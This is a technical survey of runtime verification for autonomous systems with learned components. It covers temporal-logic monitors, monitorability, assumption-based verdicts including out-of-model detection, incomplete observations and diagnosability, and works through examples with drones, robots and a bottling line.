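# Runtime verification of systems with learned components: assumptions, incomplete observation and monitor resets

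## Runtime monitors, temporal properties and learned components

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. A monitor is a program that reads observations of the system and, at each step, outputs a verdict on whether the behaviour so far satisfies a given property, violates it, or is inconclusive. The property usually concerns time, as in "the car never crosses the stop line on red" or "the robot stands still until the gate closes". Engineers write such properties in a temporal logic, and a tool translates the formula into a monitor. Much of the theory was developed for conventional software, where a monitor can read the program's variables directly.

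Cars, drones and aircraft with learned components are harder to monitor. A learned component, also called a "learning-enabled component", is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that estimates the vehicle's position from camera images. A monitor on such a vehicle often has no access to the true position and can support conclusions about it only under assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system.

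### Why engineers rarely prove a camera network correct

A runtime monitor would add little if engineers could prove before deployment that the vehicle always behaves correctly. Formal verification produces such proofs from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a mathematical statement of the property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes how machine learning makes each of these hard to supply. Its example for the property is a module in a car that has to tell humans from other objects. Developers train a network on labelled images for this task because nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels contain a human. Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the network unspecified and specifying the vehicle's behaviour instead. The requirement "keep a minimum distance from every object", for example, is easy to state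 and mentions no learned component. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, where they argue that safety requirements are about objects, spatial relations and change over time rather than pixels.

Even when the specification is about the vehicle, a proof that it keeps the minimum distance has to follow the loop from the physical state through the camera, the network and the controller back to the physical state. No equation gives the image that a camera will record in a given state. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that taxis by camera and describes the sensor and the random disturbances around it as difficult, perhaps impossible, to model precisely.

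Large images make verification harder still. Verification tools pass whole sets of states through the loop and compute an outer bound on where the system could end up. Every layer of an image-processing network makes that bound slightly too loose, and over many steps the error accumulates until the bound is useless. These tools do work for neural controllers that read a few numbers, such as position and speed. For controllers that read images, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, replaced the camera with a trained image generator and verified the loop with that substitute, on images as small as 96 by 96 grey pixels. One of their four simulated tasks was balancing a pole on a cart, a system whose state is just four numbers. Within a fixed time budget, their method left 8.18% of the starting conditions undecided,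 against 21.88% when they simply halved every dimension. This is progress, but the guarantee covers the loop with the substitute camera, and how far it carries over to a real camera depends on how faithful the substitute is.

Other tools analyse a network on its own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a contest that compares these tools for scalability and speed. Each entry needs a written specification to check, which brings back the original problem. Păsăreanu and colleagues also objected in 2023 that guarantees of this kind cover only part of the input space, and that nobody knew how to turn them into a guarantee for the whole vehicle. Finally, a network that performs well on its test images can fail when the data shift, for example under different light or after a change too small for a person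 to notice, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that it will work on the next drive.

### Testing, model checking and monitoring

Testing runs the system on a finite set of chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Model checking examines every possible execution of a model of the system, including executions that no tester would think of, but it needs the model and often fails because there are too many states. Runtime verification examines only one execution, the one in progress. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, describes the difference in terms of formal languages. Model checking checks whether one set of behaviours lies inside another, while runtime verification checks whether a single behaviour belongs to a set, which takes far less computation for most logics.

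A monitor gives no information about executions that have not happened, and it may report a violation only after the car has crossed the line. But it requires no knowledge of the system's internal workings, which makes it attractive for a vehicle whose control loop includes a network with millions of parameters. Monitoring can also be combined with analysis before deployment. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) use such analysis to construct monitors, which then run on the live system.

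### Traces and linear temporal logic

Stating a property precisely requires a finite set of atomic propositions, which are statements such as *moving* or *gate_closed* that are either true or false at each step. A trace is the sequence of states that the system produces, where each state is the set of propositions true at that step. The trace {*gate_closed*}, {*gate_closed*, *moving*}, {*moving*}, … describes a robot that starts to move behind a closed gate and is still moving when the gate opens. The theory treats traces as infinite because a controller has no built-in last step, but at any moment a monitor has received only a finite beginning of the trace, called a prefix.

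Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, describes sets of traces. Its formulas combine propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to other steps. A formula is true or false at a given step *i* of a given trace.

| Operator | Holds at step *i* when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at *i* and at every later step | G ¬*collision*: the car never collides |
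| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at *i* or at some later step | F *docked*: the robot reaches its dock |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at step *i* + 1 | X *braking*: the car brakes at the next step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step *k* ≥ *i*, and φ at every step from *i* up to *k* − 1 | *still* U *clearance*: the aircraft stands still until clearance arrives |
| Y φ (previous) | *i* > 0 and φ holds at step *i* − 1 | Y *green*: the light was green one step ago |
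| O φ (once) | φ holds at *i* or at some earlier step | O *self_test*: the drone has passed its self-test |
| H φ (historically) | φ holds at *i* and at every earlier step | H *upright*: the load has stayed upright so far |
| φ S ψ (since) | ψ holds at some step *k* ≤ *i*, and φ at every step after *k* up to *i* | *shut* S *loaded*: the door has stayed shut since loading |

The operators F and G are defined from until. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails from the current step on. O and H are defined from since in the same way. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0.

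Past operators are useful inside other operators, because a property of a whole trace is evaluated from step 0, where there is no past. For example, G(*takeoff* → O *self_test*) requires that whenever the drone takes off, it has passed its self-test at that moment or earlier. The value of the past part at step *i* depends only on steps 0 to *i*, so a monitor that receives every proposition can compute it without waiting for later steps.

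### Verdicts on a finite prefix

Formulas with future operators are different. After a thousand steps without a collision, G ¬*collision* may still turn out true or false. Neither answer would be honest, and Bauer and colleagues argue that semantics with only two truth values mislead for this reason. They define three. For a finite prefix *u* and a formula φ, the value [*u* ⊨ φ] is

- **true** if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
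- **false** if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ,
- **inconclusive**, written "?", in all other cases.

A prefix with the value true is a good prefix for φ, and one with the value false is a bad prefix. The rest are inconclusive.

Bauer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a start-up fault in C++ programs, in which a thread starts before initialisation has finished. The same pattern applies to a robot arm that must not move until calibration is complete, written ¬*move* U *calibrated*. While neither event has occurred, the monitor outputs "?". If the arm moves first, the verdict is false, because no later event can repair the fault. If calibration comes first, the verdict is true, whatever the arm does afterwards.

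Under this definition, a conclusive verdict is permanent, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one. A monitor that computes these values exactly also outputs true or false at the earliest possible step, which is when all possible continuations give the same result. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues generated monitors from a public collection of specifications for real software, the number of states stayed in the same range as the length of the formula.

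### Which properties a monitor can decide

Some formulas keep a monitor at "?" for ever. Bollig lists the idealised conditions that the standard classification of formulas assumes: the monitor observes every proposition, the property is an ordinary LTL formula, and nothing is known about the system, so any infinite sequence of states counts as a possible continuation.

Under these conditions, a formula is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, so that the violation becomes certain at an identifiable step. A formula is a *co-safety property* if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, so that success becomes certain at some step. A formula is *monitorable* if every finite prefix has some finite extension that is good or bad, so that a conclusive verdict always remains reachable.

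Every safety property is monitorable. If all continuations of a prefix *u* satisfy the formula, *u* is already good. Otherwise some continuation violates it, and by the definition of safety that violating trace has a bad prefix. If the system follows the trace far enough, the monitor will have read that prefix. The same argument with good and bad swapped shows that every co-safety property is monitorable. The converse fails, as the second-to-last row of the following table shows. The classification is Bollig's, and the final column follows from the definitions.

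| Formula | Reading | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable | Conclusive verdicts that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G*p* | *p* always holds | yes | no | yes | false |
| F*p* | *p* holds at some time | no | yes | yes | true |
| *p* U *r* | *p* holds until *r* does | no | yes | yes | true, false |
| F*p* ∨ G*r* | *p* holds at some time, or *r* always does | no | no | yes | true |
| GF*p* | *p* holds infinitely often | no | no | no | none |

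The formula *p* U *r* fails to be a safety property only because of traces on which *p* holds forever and *r* never does. Such a trace violates the formula, but every prefix of it could still be followed by *r*, which would satisfy the formula. A monitor therefore cannot reach a verdict on any of these prefixes, though later observations could still allow one.

F*p* ∨ G*r* has the weaknesses of both classes. If *r* always holds and *p* never does, the trace satisfies the formula, but no prefix can confirm this because *r* could fail at the next step. A prefix also can't confirm a violation when neither ever holds, because *p* could still occur. The formula is still monitorable because, after any prefix, one occurrence of *p* would establish that it is satisfied.

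GF*p* is the important example of a formula on which a monitor can never reach a verdict. If *p* stands for "the patrol robot visits the charging station", the formula requires the robot to keep coming back for ever. After any finite record of the patrol, however many visits it contains, the formula is true if the robot visits the station at every later step and false if it never visits again. Its truth depends entirely on the infinite remainder of the trace. Every prefix is therefore what Bauer and colleagues term *ugly*, meaning that no finite extension of it is good or bad. The monitor for GF*p* has a single state and always outputs "?", so running it provides no information.

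Formulas like this are common. Bauer and colleagues found that 43 of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the software collection produced monitors that could only ever output "?". A natural requirement for a vehicle, "every stop request leads eventually to a standstill", G(*request* → F *standstill*), has the same problem. The usual remedy is to add a deadline. If the robot has to visit the station at least once in any 500 consecutive steps, a monitor can report a violation after 500 steps without a visit.

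Monitorability is also a weak guarantee, because it means only that a verdict stays possible. The monitor may never reach one, even when the trace violates the property. For example, a robot that never reaches its dock violates F *docked*, but the monitor never outputs false. For a safety property, an endless run of "?" means that the trace satisfies the formula, because the trace has no bad prefix. For some other monitorable formulas, even an endless run of "?" doesn't count in the system's favour. Bauer and colleagues give the example ((*p* ∨ *q*) U *r*) ∨ G*p*. Its monitor outputs "?" forever on the trace with *p* at every step, which satisfies the formula, and also on the trace with only *q* at every step, which violates it.

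### What changes when a component is learned

All of this assumes that the monitor can read the truth value of every proposition. On a vehicle that steers by camera, the relevant propositions concern the physical state, which the monitor does not receive. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) specifies in its problem statement that the monitor has only the history of camera observations. Other sensors sometimes help, but as Păsăreanu and colleagues point out, the vehicle uses the network because it needs to estimate a state that it cannot read directly. A monitor that evaluates "the aircraft is on the taxiway" on the network's estimate checks only the estimate, not the aircraft's actual position. If the network is wrong, the controller steers by the wrong value and the monitor accepts it.

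A monitor can infer the system's state from its observations only under an assumption that connects the two. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, gives the example of an engineer who checks that an embedded device has started correctly by watching for a light that blinks and then turns steady. The inference is only as good as the assumption that the light works. Without any such assumption, the classical definition would allow a hidden proposition to take any value at any step, and a monitor for G*p* with *p* hidden would output "?" for ever. The monitor's conclusion therefore depends on how the environment and the other components behave. Cimatti and colleagues make that dependence explicit in the verdicts, and add a fourth verdict for observations that contradict the assumption. Assumptions can also allow a monitor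 to decide properties that no monitor could decide in the classical setting, because they rule out some of the continuations that kept the verdict open.

Permanent verdicts also cause problems when a system keeps running after a violation. A final "false" is enough for a program that crashes at the first fault. But a car that drifts out of its lane and corrects itself still needs monitoring, and its monitor for G *in_lane* will output "false" for the rest of the journey. Restarting the monitor would allow a new verdict, but it would discard everything the earlier observations had established about the hidden state, possibly including that a sensor had failed.

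## Stating assumptions and the four verdicts they produce

A monitor can use an assumption only if an engineer has written it in machine-readable form. Cimatti and colleagues express assumptions as a transition system, K, that generates exactly the traces the engineer considers possible. K can come from design models, operators' knowledge of the system, or physical laws. It may describe the whole system in detail or consist of a single constraint.

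### An assumption as a transition system

K has four parts:

- a finite set V of Boolean variables, so that a state is an assignment of true or false to each of them,
- an initial condition Θ, which fixes the states in which a trace may start,
- a transition relation ρ, which fixes the states that may follow each state,
- a set J of fairness conditions, each of which must hold at infinitely many steps.

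A trace belongs to K if it starts in a state that satisfies Θ, follows ρ at every step and meets every condition in J. L(K) is the set of these traces.

For example, a delivery drone carries two parcels, so the engineer assumes that its hatch opens at most twice. The proposition *p* holds when a customer requests a parcel, and *s* holds while the hatch is open to release one. To express the assumption, V contains *p*, *s* and a counter *c* that runs from 0 to 4, which three Boolean variables can encode. The hatch is open exactly when *c* is odd. Θ requires *c* to start at 0 or 1, and ρ lets it stay the same or grow by one at each step, up to 4. When *c* reaches 4, the hatch has closed for the second time and stays closed. K leaves *p* unconstrained because customers can request a parcel at any time, and J is empty.

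Fairness conditions express that something will eventually happen, without setting a deadline. For example, the operator of a conveyor belt may know that the belt always starts moving again, but not how soon. Initial states and transitions alone can't express this without setting a maximum waiting time. The fairness condition *belt_moving* expresses it by excluding the traces on which the belt stops for good.

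### The definition

At each step *i* the monitor receives an observation μᵢ, which is a condition on the variables that it can observe, such as "*p* is true and *s* is false". After *n* steps it has received the sequence μ = μ₀ … μₙ₋₁. The traces of K that are compatible with this sequence are

L_K(μ) = { *w* ∈ L(K) : the state *wᵢ* satisfies μᵢ for every *i* < *n* }.

Each trace in this set is infinite. It contains one possible past, including values for the variables that the monitor could not observe, and one possible future. For a property φ evaluated from step 0, the verdict is

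- **out-of-model** (×) if L_K(μ) is empty,
- **true under the assumption** if L_K(μ) is not empty and every trace in it satisfies φ,
- **false under the assumption** if L_K(μ) is not empty and every trace in it violates φ,
- **inconclusive** (?) if some traces in L_K(μ) satisfy φ and others violate it.

The definition has to treat the empty set separately, because "every trace satisfies φ" and "every trace violates φ" are both trivially true of it. If K allows every trace and the monitor observes every variable, the out-of-model verdict never occurs and the other three verdicts are the classical ones of Bauer and colleagues.

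A verdict of true or false is guaranteed to be correct if the system's actual trace belongs to K and the observations are accurate, because the actual trace is then in L_K(μ). Under the same conditions, out-of-model can't occur, so an out-of-model verdict proves that the assumption or an observation was wrong. A false assumption doesn't always produce this verdict, however, because it can remain compatible with everything the monitor observes.

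Assumptions also increase the computation that monitoring requires. Before the first observation, L_K(μ) is L(K), so the monitor's initial verdict is "true" exactly when every trace of K satisfies φ (provided K has any traces). This is the same condition a model checker tests. Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, concludes that monitoring under assumptions can't in general take less computation than model checking, measured by the combined size of K and φ. An engineer who writes a very detailed K may therefore face the same state explosion that made model checking impractical.

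### How verdicts change

Cimatti and colleagues order the verdicts by how definite they are. Inconclusive is at the bottom, true and false are above it on the same level, and out-of-model is at the top. Without resets, a monitor's verdict can only stay where it is or move up, because each new observation can remove traces from L_K(μ) but never add any. A true verdict can therefore change only to out-of-model, when no trace remains, and never to false. An inconclusive verdict can change to any of the other three.

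Unlike a classical conclusive verdict, one reached under an assumption can be withdrawn. If the monitor later reports an out-of-model verdict, anyone who acted on the earlier verdict learns that it relied on a false assumption.

The same argument applies when the assumption changes. If K₂ allows only some of the traces that K₁ allows, then L_K₂(μ) is a subset of L_K₁(μ), and the verdict under K₂ is at least as definite as the verdict under K₁ for the same observations. But a more definite verdict need not be more accurate, since an engineer can make almost any monitor conclusive by choosing strong enough assumptions.

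Two assumptions can even produce opposite verdicts when neither includes the other. Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, give an example that fits a patrol robot. The property is that the robot visits station *a* infinitely often or station *b* infinitely often, and the monitor also observes an event *c*, such as the start of the night shift. One assumption is that after *c* the robot keeps returning to *a* for ever. The other is that it visits *b* only finitely often and, once *c* has occurred, *a* only finitely often too. When *c* occurs, the monitor outputs "true" under the first assumption and "false" under the second. If the traces of both are allowed, the monitor outputs "?" for ever after *c*, because no finite record shows which assumption holds.

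### Predictive monitors and newly monitorable properties

The drone's property, G(*p* → F*s*) ("every request eventually leads to a release"), has the same form as the earlier requirement about stop requests, so without an assumption its monitor always outputs "?". The drone's K rules out some of the futures that keep the verdict undecided. In the following run, the second column lists the propositions that are true at each step.

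| Step | True propositions | Counter *c* | Verdict without assumption | Verdict under K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *p* | 0 | ? | ? |
| 1 | *s* | 1 | ? | ? |
| 2 | none | 2 | ? | ? |
| 3 | *p* | 2 | ? | ? |
| 4 | *s* | 3 | ? | ? |
| 5 | none | 4 | ? | ? |
| 6 | *p* | 4 | ? | false |
| 7 | *s* | none fits | ? | out-of-model |

At step 3 a request is open, but one parcel remains, so the verdict stays inconclusive. By step 5 the drone is empty, but the verdict is still inconclusive because no request is waiting and the trace satisfies the property if none ever comes. When a request arrives at step 6, the monitor immediately outputs "false", since K has no trace on which the hatch opens again. If the hatch opens a third time anyway, as at step 7, the assumption was wrong and the verdict becomes out-of-model. This monitor never outputs "true", because another request is always possible.

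Cimatti and colleagues call an assumption *valuable* for a property if, for some observations, it turns an inconclusive verdict into true or false. It may do this by revealing the value of a hidden variable or, as with the drone, by ruling out some possible futures. A monitor that reaches a verdict earlier because the assumption rules out some futures is *predictive*.

Henzinger and Saraç adapt the definition of monitorability to assumptions by counting only the prefixes and continuations that K allows. The drone's property is monitorable in this sense because, whatever has happened so far, the drone could still use up its parcels and then receive another request. Henzinger and Saraç reach the same result for requests and acknowledgements by assuming instead that if two requests arrive with no acknowledgement between them, no acknowledgement will ever follow. Two unanswered requests in a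 row then prove a violation. This assumption would suit a device that hangs when overloaded.

They also construct, for any given property, assumptions that make it monitorable. For some properties these assumptions are useless because the engineer would have to assume the answer. For example, when applied to "*a* holds infinitely often", their three constructions produce the property itself, its negation, and an assumption that no trace satisfies.

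Strengthening an assumption can also destroy monitorability. Henzinger and Saraç give an example with the same form as the requirement "the car never collides, and from some point on it stays parked for good", G¬*collision* ∧ FG *parked*. With no assumption this is monitorable, because a collision at any time would refute it. If the engineer assumes that the car never collides, a collision can no longer produce the verdict "false", and the monitor outputs "?" for as long as the assumption holds. This is consistent with the ordering result, which compares verdicts on the same observations, because a run with a collision used to receive "false" and now receives the more definite out-of-model. Henzinger and Saraç also prove that a property that is safety or co-safety under an assumption keeps that status, and so remains monitorable, under every stronger assumption. An engineer who monitors "the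 aircraft never leaves the taxiway" can therefore add assumptions without losing monitorability.

### Tests on specification patterns and a bottling line

How often an assumption helps depends on the property. Cimatti and colleagues tested this in 2019 on a standard collection of 55 LTL patterns, which other researchers had distilled from more than 500 specifications. For each pattern, they generated one monitor without an assumption and one with the assumption, as for the drone, that there are at most two phases in which *s* holds. They ran the monitors on 500 random traces of 50 states each and counted the observations each monitor needed to reach a conclusive verdict.

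Eight properties became monitorable, in the weaker sense that some observations now led to a conclusive verdict. Fifteen monitors, including those for these eight properties, were predictive. Cimatti and colleagues report a difference on 372 of the 500 traces for the pattern "*s* responds to *p* after *q* until *r*", and on 288 for a variant in which *s* and then *t* must respond. But only five of the fifteen monitors showed a difference on more than 50 traces, and none of those five was for a newly monitorable property, so verdicts for the eight remained rare on random traces.

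The researchers concede that this assumption may look artificial. They also generated all the traces to obey it, so the test measures how much a true assumption helps but not how much harm a false one could do.

Their more realistic example is a model of a bottling line. A belt carries bottles through three positions. A machine adds a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and any bottle at position 2 while the belt is stopped must contain both. A hidden fault can make a filling operation fail. The assumption K is this model, in which ingredients don't appear or vanish without cause and the belt never stops permanently.

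In the researchers' trace, a fault occurs at state 4 and a bottle misses its red ingredient. The monitor without K outputs "false" at state 10, after the bottle has reached position 2. The monitor with K outputs "false" at state 6, before the bottle has moved to position 1. It could not do so at state 4 because, as Tian explains, the model allows the machine to fill the bottle on another attempt before the belt moves. Once that chance has passed, the bottle is certain to arrive incomplete. This early verdict also depends on the fairness condition, because if the belt could stop for ever, the bottle might never reach position 2 and there might never be a violation.

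With four states' notice, a recovery process could remove the bottle and save the green ingredient. But the trace is a single example, which the researchers found by using a model checker to search for a run on which the monitor with K was conclusive while the other was not. It proves that early warning is possible on this line but doesn't show how often it would occur.

### Why the assumption has to stay outside the formula

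An engineer might instead try using an ordinary LTL monitor to check the implication ψ → φ, where ψ expresses the assumption and φ is the property. For the drone, ψ can state that the hatch opens at most twice, and φ is G(*p* → F*s*).

At step 6 of the drone's run, the monitor under K outputs "false". The implication monitor outputs "?", because the hatch could still open a third time, which would make ψ false and the implication true. If the drone behaves as assumed and the hatch stays closed, the verdict remains "?" forever and the implication monitor never reports the violation. If the hatch opens at step 7, the implication monitor permanently outputs "true", reporting a failed assumption as success, whereas the monitor under K would output "out-of-model".

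Tian's thesis states that the two kinds of monitor can disagree even when LTL can express the assumption. For fully observed systems, the 2019 paper by Cimatti and colleagues had equated monitoring the implication with predictive monitoring, but the drone's step 6 contradicts this.

The conjunction ψ ∧ φ is no better. It gives "false" at step 6, but it also gives "false" if the hatch opens three times without any request, even though the property itself has not been violated. It also can't give "true" until the observations have proved the assumption, and they can never prove an assumption such as "the hatch never opens a third time". Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues reject both encodings in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions* because neither lets the monitor infer anything about uncertain or future inputs. Their example is the assumption that *q* holds at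 the step after every *p*. If a monitor finds *q* false now, it can conclude that *p* was false one step ago, even if the reading of *p* never arrived. A monitor that must allow for the assumption being false can't conclude this. Like Cimatti and colleagues, they add a separate output for a breach of the assumption.

Leucker (2012), in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, had already proposed a way to exclude impossible futures. This predictive semantics evaluates the formula only on continuations of the observed trace that a model of the program allows. The model must be an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every trace the program can produce. If the system stays inside the model, and the monitor observes everything and is never reset, Leucker's verdicts match those of Cimatti and colleagues (2019). If the system leaves the model, Leucker's semantics is undefined,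 but the 2019 definition still gives a verdict.

For a program whose source code is available, an engineer may be able to prove that the model includes every run. Another predictive method analyses the monitored program's code to compute the next few inputs, then evaluates the property on the extended trace. Its prediction can't be wrong, but it covers only a single finite continuation. A vehicle's surroundings have no source code to analyse. Tian similarly explains the word "assumption" by noting that physical systems can behave differently from their models at run time. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the method to systems with infinitely many states and keeps the out-of-model check. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues,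 2024) applies assumptions to real-time properties.

### False assumptions that no observation contradicts

The out-of-model verdict detects a false assumption only when the observations rule out every trace of K, so it can miss one, as in this example. A robot has to stand still until a gate closes (*still* U *closed*). The monitor can observe whether the robot moves, but not whether the gate is closed. Instead, it receives *seen_closed*, the output of a camera network. K consists of one constraint, that *seen_closed* and *closed* have the same value at every step. In the following run, the gate is open throughout, but from step 1 the network mistakes a parked lorry for the closed gate.

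| Step | Network's output | Robot | Actual gate | Verdict under K | Actual status of the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | still | open | ? | undecided |
| 1 | closed | still | open | true | undecided |
| 2 | closed | moving | open | true | violated |

At step 1, the gate is closed and the robot has stood still in every trace of K that fits the observations, so "true" is the correct verdict by the definition. At step 2 the robot drives off and violates the property, but the verdict remains "true" and will stay that way whatever the network and the robot do next. This monitor can never output out-of-model, because for any sequence of observations K contains a matching trace in which the gate does exactly what the network reports.

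The problem remains even with full observation. Suppose a monitor observes everything on the bottling line and checks the property "the belt moves at some time". Because of the fairness condition, the verdict is "true" before the first observation. If the motor has burnt out, the verdict stays "true" however long the belt stands still, because after any finite standstill K still contains traces on which the belt moves later. No finite record can refute an assumption that something happens eventually. Adding a deadline would make the assumption refutable, but it would also make it a stronger claim about the motor.

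The engineer could instead weaken the assumption about the gate and allow the network to be wrong for up to two steps in a row. The verdict in the run above then stays inconclusive at steps 1 and 2, which is all that the evidence supports. By the ordering result, the weaker assumption gives less definite verdicts, and the robot may have to wait longer for a "true" even when the network is accurate. The weaker assumption can still fail in the same way. If the robot waits and the network reports a closed gate at steps 1, 2 and 3, the monitor outputs "true" at step 3 with the gate still open. The number of consecutive errors the engineer should allow for depends on the network and on what the rest of the system can tolerate.

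A second source of information helps more. Suppose the gate has a contact switch, and K also includes the assumption that the switch is on exactly when the gate is closed. At step 1 the network reports a closed gate while the switch is off. No trace of K fits both readings, so the monitor outputs "out-of-model" before the robot moves. This verdict doesn't show whether the network or the switch has failed, and the monitor can detect the failure this way only if the two disagree. If the switch has also jammed in the "on" position, the observations are compatible with K again and the verdict at step 1 is "true".

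## What a monitor can know from incomplete observations

Even when the assumption and all the readings are correct, a monitor may receive too little information to reach a verdict. How much it can determine depends on which readings are missing, what the assumption rules out, and how the monitor represents uncertainty.

### Observations as sets of possible states

Sensor observations can be incomplete in three ways. Some variables are never visible, like the fault on the bottling line. Others are visible only at some steps, because a radio link drops out or the sun blinds a camera. Sensors may also reveal a relation between two variables without revealing the value of either. For example, a scale under a delivery drone with left and right compartments may register the weight of one parcel. If *p* means "the left compartment is loaded" and *q* means "the right compartment is loaded", the monitor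 can infer that exactly one of *p* and *q* holds, but not which.

Cimatti and colleagues handle all three kinds by treating each observation as a Boolean formula that represents the set of states satisfying it. A variable that is never visible appears in no observation, so the observations by themselves always allow both of its values. When a reading is missing, the formula for that step omits the variable. If nothing arrives, the formula is "true", which every state satisfies, so the observation shows only that the system has taken another step. The reading from the scale becomes (*p* ∧ ¬*q*) ∨ (¬*p* ∧ *q*), which allows two of the four combinations.

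| Step | What arrives | Formula | Loaded compartments that the formula allows | Still possible if nobody moves the parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the scale registers one parcel | exactly one of *p*, *q* | left only, or right only | left only, or right only |
| 1 | nothing | true | any combination | left only, or right only |
| 2 | a camera image of the empty left compartment | ¬*p* | right only, or neither | right only |

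The last column adds the assumption that nobody loads or unloads the drone during these steps. The image at step 2 then rules out the entire trace with the parcel on the left, so the monitor can conclude that the right compartment was already loaded at step 0, although no reading showed this at the time.

All this requires the readings to be correct, because a wrong one can exclude the actual state. The monitor must also match each reading to the step it belongs to, which it can't do reliably when timestamps are uncertain.

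### Why the monitor keeps whole sets

A simpler monitor would label each variable "true", "false" or "unknown" and evaluate the property from the labels. After the scale's reading, *p* and *q* are both unknown, so *p* ∨ *q* is also unknown, and this monitor can't conclude that the drone is carrying anything. The monitor that tracks the set of possible states can conclude this, because *p* ∨ *q* holds in both remaining states. It can also conclude that *p* ∧ *q* is false. The simpler monitor evaluates even *p* ∨ ¬*p* as unknown, although it is true whatever the value of *p*.

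When the camera later shows that the left compartment is empty, the monitor with labels changes *p* to "false" but leaves *q* at "unknown", because it never stored the relation between them. The advantage of labels is that they take less memory, since the monitor stores only *n* labels for *n* variables, whereas a set can contain up to 2ⁿ states.

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) addresses a basic mistake in standard LTL monitors, which treat a proposition that is absent from a step as false even if the monitor couldn't observe it. The paper's example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility and may abort its mission only if it detects gamma radiation, written G(¬γ → ¬*abort*). In one run, the rover detects gamma radiation and correctly aborts. The monitor can't distinguish gamma from alpha or beta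 radiation, so γ is missing from its input, and a standard monitor outputs "false".

To prevent this, Ferrando and Malvone group the propositions that the monitor can't tell apart and give each group two markers. One marker appears when every member is true, and the other when every member is false. If the members differ, neither appears. Besides the verdicts true, false and inconclusive, their monitor has three more: the property will stay undefined, it can no longer come out false, or it can no longer come out true. On the rover's run, the monitor gives the last of these instead of a false alarm. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever this monitor outputs "true" or "false", a monitor with complete observations gives the same verdict.

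But the markers lose relations just as labels do. Suppose the rule allows the rover to abort if it detects any kind of radiation. When the rover turns back, gamma radiation is present and the other two kinds are not, so both markers vanish and the monitor can't evaluate the rule. Yet by definition, both markers vanish only when at least one member of the group is true and at least one is false. If the monitor were given this fact as a formula, it would conclude that the rover was allowed to abort.

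### Knowledge as truth on every compatible trace

Bollig describes verdicts in terms of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. An observer sees a fixed subset of the propositions at every step. Two traces of the system model are indistinguishable at step *k* if they give the observer the same observations up to that step. In this technical sense, the observer *knows* a formula at step *k* if the formula holds at that step on every trace of the model that is indistinguishable from the actual one.

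For a property φ of the whole trace, the verdict is "true" if the observer knows that φ holds from the first step, "false" if it knows that φ does not hold from the first step, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

With the model as the assumption, Bollig's verdicts are the same as those of Cimatti and colleagues, except that he has no out-of-model verdict because he considers only traces that belong to the model. Knowledge in this sense is reliable only if the system stays inside the model. Outside it, the knowledge attributed to a monitor can be false, as it was when a lorry was misidentified as a closed gate.

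Bollig's observer, unlike that of Cimatti and colleagues, never misses a reading of a visible proposition. An engineer can still represent missed readings by adding propositions such as "the camera reported a closed gate" and "no reading arrived" to the model. The engineer then has to specify in the model when readings can be missed.

### Errors that leave traces and errors that don't

Epistemic formulas can also express what a monitor will be able to know before anyone builds it. If *e* denotes a hidden error, the formula G(*e* → F Know(O *e*)) requires that after every error the observer eventually knows that an error has occurred. The system is *diagnosable* with delay *D* if the observer always knows this within *D* steps of the error.

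Bollig compares four small systems, which can stand for four drone designs. In each, the observer can see *p* ("the drone reports normal operation") and *r* ("the drone reports reduced power"), but not *e* ("a rotor cracks"). Each system can also run forever without an error, and the observer then sees *p* at every step.

| System | What happens on a trace with an error | What the observer sees | When the observer knows |
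|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | *p* holds at the error and for one more step, then *r* for ever | *p* … *p*, *r*, *r*, … | two steps after the error |
| S₂ | *p* holds at every step | *p*, *p*, *p*, … | never |
| S₃ | *p* fails at the step of the error only | *p* … *p*, blank, *p*, … | at the step of the error |
| S₄ | *p* holds at the error and for any finite number of further steps, then *r* for ever | *p* … *p*, *r*, *r*, … | eventually, with no limit on the delay |

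In S₁ and S₄, the report of reduced power proves that a rotor has cracked, because no error-free trace contains that report. In S₂, a trace with an error produces the same observations as one without, so the monitor can't tell them apart even with a better algorithm or a longer wait.

In S₃ the only evidence is a single step at which neither report arrives. Bollig's observer recognises this step because it receives something at every step, even if it is blank. If the link silently dropped blank steps, the observer would see an unbroken series of *p*, and S₃ would be as hopeless as S₂. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines message loss as this kind of removal of a step from the record. An engineer who wants to use missing reports as evidence therefore needs a clock or a sequence number that reveals the gap.

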